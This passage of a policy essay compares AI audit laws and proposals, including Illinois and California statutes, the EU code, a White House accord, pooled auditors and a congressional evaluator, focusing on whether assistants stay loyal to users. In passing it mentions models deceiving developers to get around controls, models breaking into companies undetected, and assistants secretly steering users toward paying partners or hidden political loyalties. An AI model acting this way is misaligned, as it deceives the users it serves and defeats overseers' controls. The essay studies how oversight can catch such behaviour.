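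Loyalty to users is almost entirely out of scope. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. An assistant that overcharged 20 million travellers by €50 each would cost them €1 billion. A prosecutor might argue that this was theft by false pretence, but 20 million bookings don't look like a single incident.

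The Act requires developers to report any model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. It has no such rule for models that deceive their users. It also forbids developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not about advertising, so a false promise that ads don't influence answers would have to be pursued under ordinary consumer law.

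### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires anybody to undergo an audit.

SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A designated organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment is at market rates and does not depend on the result. It must be operationally independent of that company and report changes in its funding to the state every year. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations whose conflicts of interest impair their independence.

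CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under earlier versions of the bill, the attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care if the model injured somebody. That presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

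BSA, a software industry group, called the scheme premature because California has not decided which uses of AI need an audit or what an audit should evaluate. The objection is fair for loyalty, since the state could designate a verifier that is excellent at assessing weapons risks but has never tested a shopping assistant. But Illinois developers will need qualified auditors from 2028, and a state that waits for a mandate before setting standards will have no qualified auditors ready.

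AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. Its independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- an auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count;
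- it may not examine systems or controls that it designed or operated for the client;
- nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while working on its audit;
- nobody may audit a former employer within 12 months of leaving it, if they had a material role in the matters under audit.

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job there days later.

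Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules, which are strict about self-review. This avoids duplication, but it also means that the accountancy board investigates when the state suspects an accounting firm of a violation.

An audit firm may not stop its employees from reporting the firm's breaches of the law to the state, or punish them for it. This protection might have helped Carl Bass at Andersen. The audit report to the client must also describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, but the law doesn't require the client to publish the report.

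A covered audit is one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. No California law yet requires an assistant to be loyal to its user, so a firm could probably sell loyalty audits there without registering. If the state adopted a duty of loyalty like the one Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, the registration rules would apply to those audits.

### Promises, codes and drafts

New York State's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not require audits. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for mandatory audits in both the RAISE Act and California's earlier frontier AI law, but that neither final law included them.

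The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Companies that sign it commit to having independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. The companies choose the evaluators, and they may skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if a genuine search finds nobody qualified. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks, which is closer to the question of loyalty to users than the Illinois definition is, but it concerns manipulation on a scale that threatens society.

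On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

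The US AI accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company picks its own. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a model that steered customers to paying partners on the company's orders would pass. Amazon, which runs both a shop and a shopping assistant, did not sign, although its founder attended.

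The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026, is the only American proposal among these that deals directly with whose interests an assistant serves. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would list those that meet baseline standards for privacy and security. The draft would also prohibit agents from acting in ways that benefit the provider "to the detriment of the user". Genasci Smith and colleagues mention no audit. Without one, the FTC would have to rely on users to report that an agent was steering them, which users rarely notice. The wording may also miss a secret loyalty to a government or a politician, because the provider need not benefit from it.

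Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and that its guidelines require disclosure of connections that might materially affect an endorsement's credibility. The FTC hasn't said how it will apply this power or the guidelines to agents. An independent audit showing a 12-point gap in favour of a paying partner would be useful evidence in an FTC case.

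| Rule | Outside audit required? | Who selects and pays | Main independence rules | How often | Loyalty to users in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring software | Yes | Employer or vendor | No role in the tool, no financial interest | Yearly | No, bias in hiring only |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for the largest platforms | Platform | Limits on related services, ten-year maximum, no fee tied to results | Yearly | Partly, through rules such as ad labelling |
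| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Developer | No mutual financial interest, no pay tied to results | Yearly | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Company, if it wants an assessment | State criteria due by 2028 | Not set | Possible, depending on the criteria |
| California AB 1405 | No | Company | No impairing relationship, no review of own work | Not set | Only if another state law requires it |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Developer, if it uses third parties | None found in the legal summaries | Not set | No |
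| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | By model | Only large-scale manipulation |
| White House accord | Promised, not enforceable | Company selects, payment not addressed | "Independent", without a definition | Not set | No |
| AI AGENT Act (draft) | None described | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Yes |

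Wherever these rules provide for an outside audit, the audited company chooses the auditor. They differ mainly in which other ties they forbid.

### Disclosure, waiting periods and limits on other business

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), accepts that private firms will audit AI companies and tries to improve those firms' conduct. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and says that ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies "should also be urgently explored". AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, takes a similar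 approach and also addresses the evaluator's other business with the company.

Disclosure doesn't remove an auditor's conflicts of interest, but it lets readers give a report less weight, as they might if they learned that Accenture also sells Anthropic's products to its customers. A waiting period before auditors can work for a company they audited makes the prospect of a job there a weaker reason to be lenient. A limit on other business with the company addresses the conflict Andersen had as both Enron's auditor and its consultant.

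Waiting periods and limits on an auditor's other business both have drawbacks in a small field. If 60 people were qualified to audit leading models and ten of them moved between auditors and AI companies each year, a 12-month wait would keep about ten people, or one in six, away from the work they know best at any given time. Limiting an auditor's other business can also make it more dependent on each audit. A firm that only audits five AI companies could lose a fifth of its income if one of them left. It's hard to find an auditor that is large enough to do without a client and has no other business with it.

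Brundage and colleagues also rank audits by how much confidence they justify, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. At AAL-4, which they say is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the audited company. A lower level may be enough for most safety questions, because the company generally doesn't want its models to help terrorists. But the company may have something to hide about whether its models are loyal to users, so an audit that relies on its word is weakest on that question.

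The paper's four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction. An accidental bias that harmed users would count as unintended behaviour. A commission rule that works as the deployer intended fits none of the categories well, although the list could easily be extended to cover it. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would receive more work under the proposal, though the paper says contributing to it does not imply agreement with every claim.

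The paper recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to supervise the auditors. It could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. This would help with auditors who report too little because nobody checks them. But like the PCAOB, the body would depend on whichever officials approve its standards or its budget.

### Licensed private verifiers

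Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, want the government to license verifiers and let a private industry grow around them. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, under which licensed organisations would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Their main evidence is that the public learned of the 2026 hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is slightly overstated for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had also noticed, but when Anthropic's models broke into three companies, nobody detected it at the time.

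They expect independent verification to attract engineers and auditors who now work inside AI companies, and to give insurers a basis for their prices. Freedman runs Fathom, which, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, sponsored California's SB 813, so he is arguing for a model that his organisation promotes.

Licensing keeps out incompetent verifiers, but it doesn't stop a company from picking the most lenient of the competent ones. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each would independently fail a disloyal assistant 80% of the time. A company that must use the first verifier it approaches has a 20% chance of passing, while one that can privately consult all five before choosing has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding one that will pass it. Real verifiers' judgements would be correlated, which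 lowers the 67% figure, but a verifier that wants the contract also has a reason to pass the assistant.

Regulators could reduce shopping for lenient verifiers without choosing the verifier themselves. They could require a company to register each audit before it starts and to publish every result, including those of abandoned audits. They could also compare verifiers' pass rates, or have a second verifier recheck a random sample of passes. Gujarat's experience with certified auditors weighs against licensing verifiers without such checks.

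Insurers might be better customers for auditors than the audited companies are, since insurers pay for accidents and want to know the risks in advance. This works for a hacked network, where somebody can claim for the damage. But a traveller who doesn't know that an AI assistant steered them into overpaying by €50 makes no claim, so the insurer has no loss to avoid. Insurers would start to care about such steering only if a duty of loyalty made companies liable for it.

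### A common pool

Companies could be required to pay into a fund that assigns auditors at random. The Gujarat experiment combined this arrangement with rechecks and bonuses, and its auditors reported far more honestly. Under random assignment, auditors don't have to fear losing a client, and companies can't look for a lenient auditor.

The money would be easy to raise. A levy of 0.05% on a provider with $20 billion in yearly revenue would bring in $10 million. If providers paid in proportion to revenue, the largest would pay the most but would have no say in which auditor it received. Companies could still object to an auditor for good reason, such as its also advising a competitor. The fund would have to judge these objections, since a company that could veto several auditors could again shop for one it liked.

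Auditors need computing as well as money. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used free model usage from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the California State Senate. If a fund paid auditors' salaries but left them to ask the audited company for computing, they would still partly depend on that company. In a loyalty audit, an auditor who uses the provider's own model to read thousands of transcripts is also relying on the loyalty of the model under suspicion. The fund should pay for another company's model, or for an open one that the auditor runs itself.

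Pooling shifts the conflict of interest to whoever controls the fund. Providers that can't threaten an auditor can still lobby for a smaller levy or a shorter list of questions. The SEC's cuts to the PCAOB's budget in 2026 show that a compulsory levy can shrink. Setting the levy in law for several years at a time would help, as long as officials could not divert the money.

### Consumer organisations

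A consumer organisation can choose which assistants to test without asking the companies, and can pay for the tests from subscriptions or donations. It buys the products like any other customer, so the companies have no audit contract they could threaten to cancel. California's SB 813 allows non-profits to apply for designation as official verifiers, so a consumer organisation could become one if it meets the state's criteria.

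The drawback of this independence is limited access. A consumer organisation would see only what a customer sees, and none of the laws above gives an uninvited tester the right to see commission contracts or ranking code. It may also be tempted to find scandals, because they attract more subscribers than a report of no significant difference. Organisations that earn commission when readers buy through their links have the same kind of conflict as the travel site. Publishing the test plan before the results would limit the temptation to find scandals, and a legal right to request documents after finding a suspicious gap would provide some of the missing access.

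### A government auditor, and which branch should run it

Government officials don't depend on fees from AI companies, and the law could give them a right to inspect those companies. The American government has begun to examine models, but only with the companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 lets it spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews. Users have little reason to rely on a review if they can't read its criteria.

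The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* accepts the need for a public examiner but argues that it should not be in the executive branch. Government agencies have good reasons to look for a model that favours a foreign state or its own developer, but no such reason to look for one that favours the president or another executive branch official. The essay argues that every body now positioned to evaluate the leading models is inside that branch, and reports that their evaluations are classified.

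The executive can also influence the companies. It buys their products, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. It also grants or withholds export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. The essay gives the example of Biden administration officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts. Lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without ruling on the merits. A company that depends on a regulator also learns to guess what the regulator would like, so an official can get favouritism without asking for it.

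The essay therefore proposes that Congress create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or in a similarly insulated new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and publish its findings where possible. AI companies might welcome this, because if an official wanted a hidden favour, they could reply that the tests would reveal it. That reply would be more convincing if auditors were better at finding planted loyalties than the experiments suggest.

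Moving the auditor out of the executive branch removes the conflict of interest the essay describes but creates another. A majority party in Congress might prefer a model that summarises bills in its favour, and it controls the auditor's budget. The president also nominates the head of the GAO, although from a list that a congressional commission draws up. Still, the opposition in Congress can read the reports and complain, and the GAO is used to reporting findings the government dislikes. The case for a legislative auditor seems strong for audits of political loyalty.

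The proposal is weaker on commercial loyalty, because an evaluator checking whether a model obeys the law and the Constitution has no particular reason to test which airline it favours. But the evaluator would be testing the same commercial models that companies build on, so a finding that a model favours its own maker would also be useful to travellers. Someone else would still have to audit a travel site's ranking software and commission contracts. The essay suggests that until Congress acts, non-profits can start by testing the commercial assistants that congressional offices already use.
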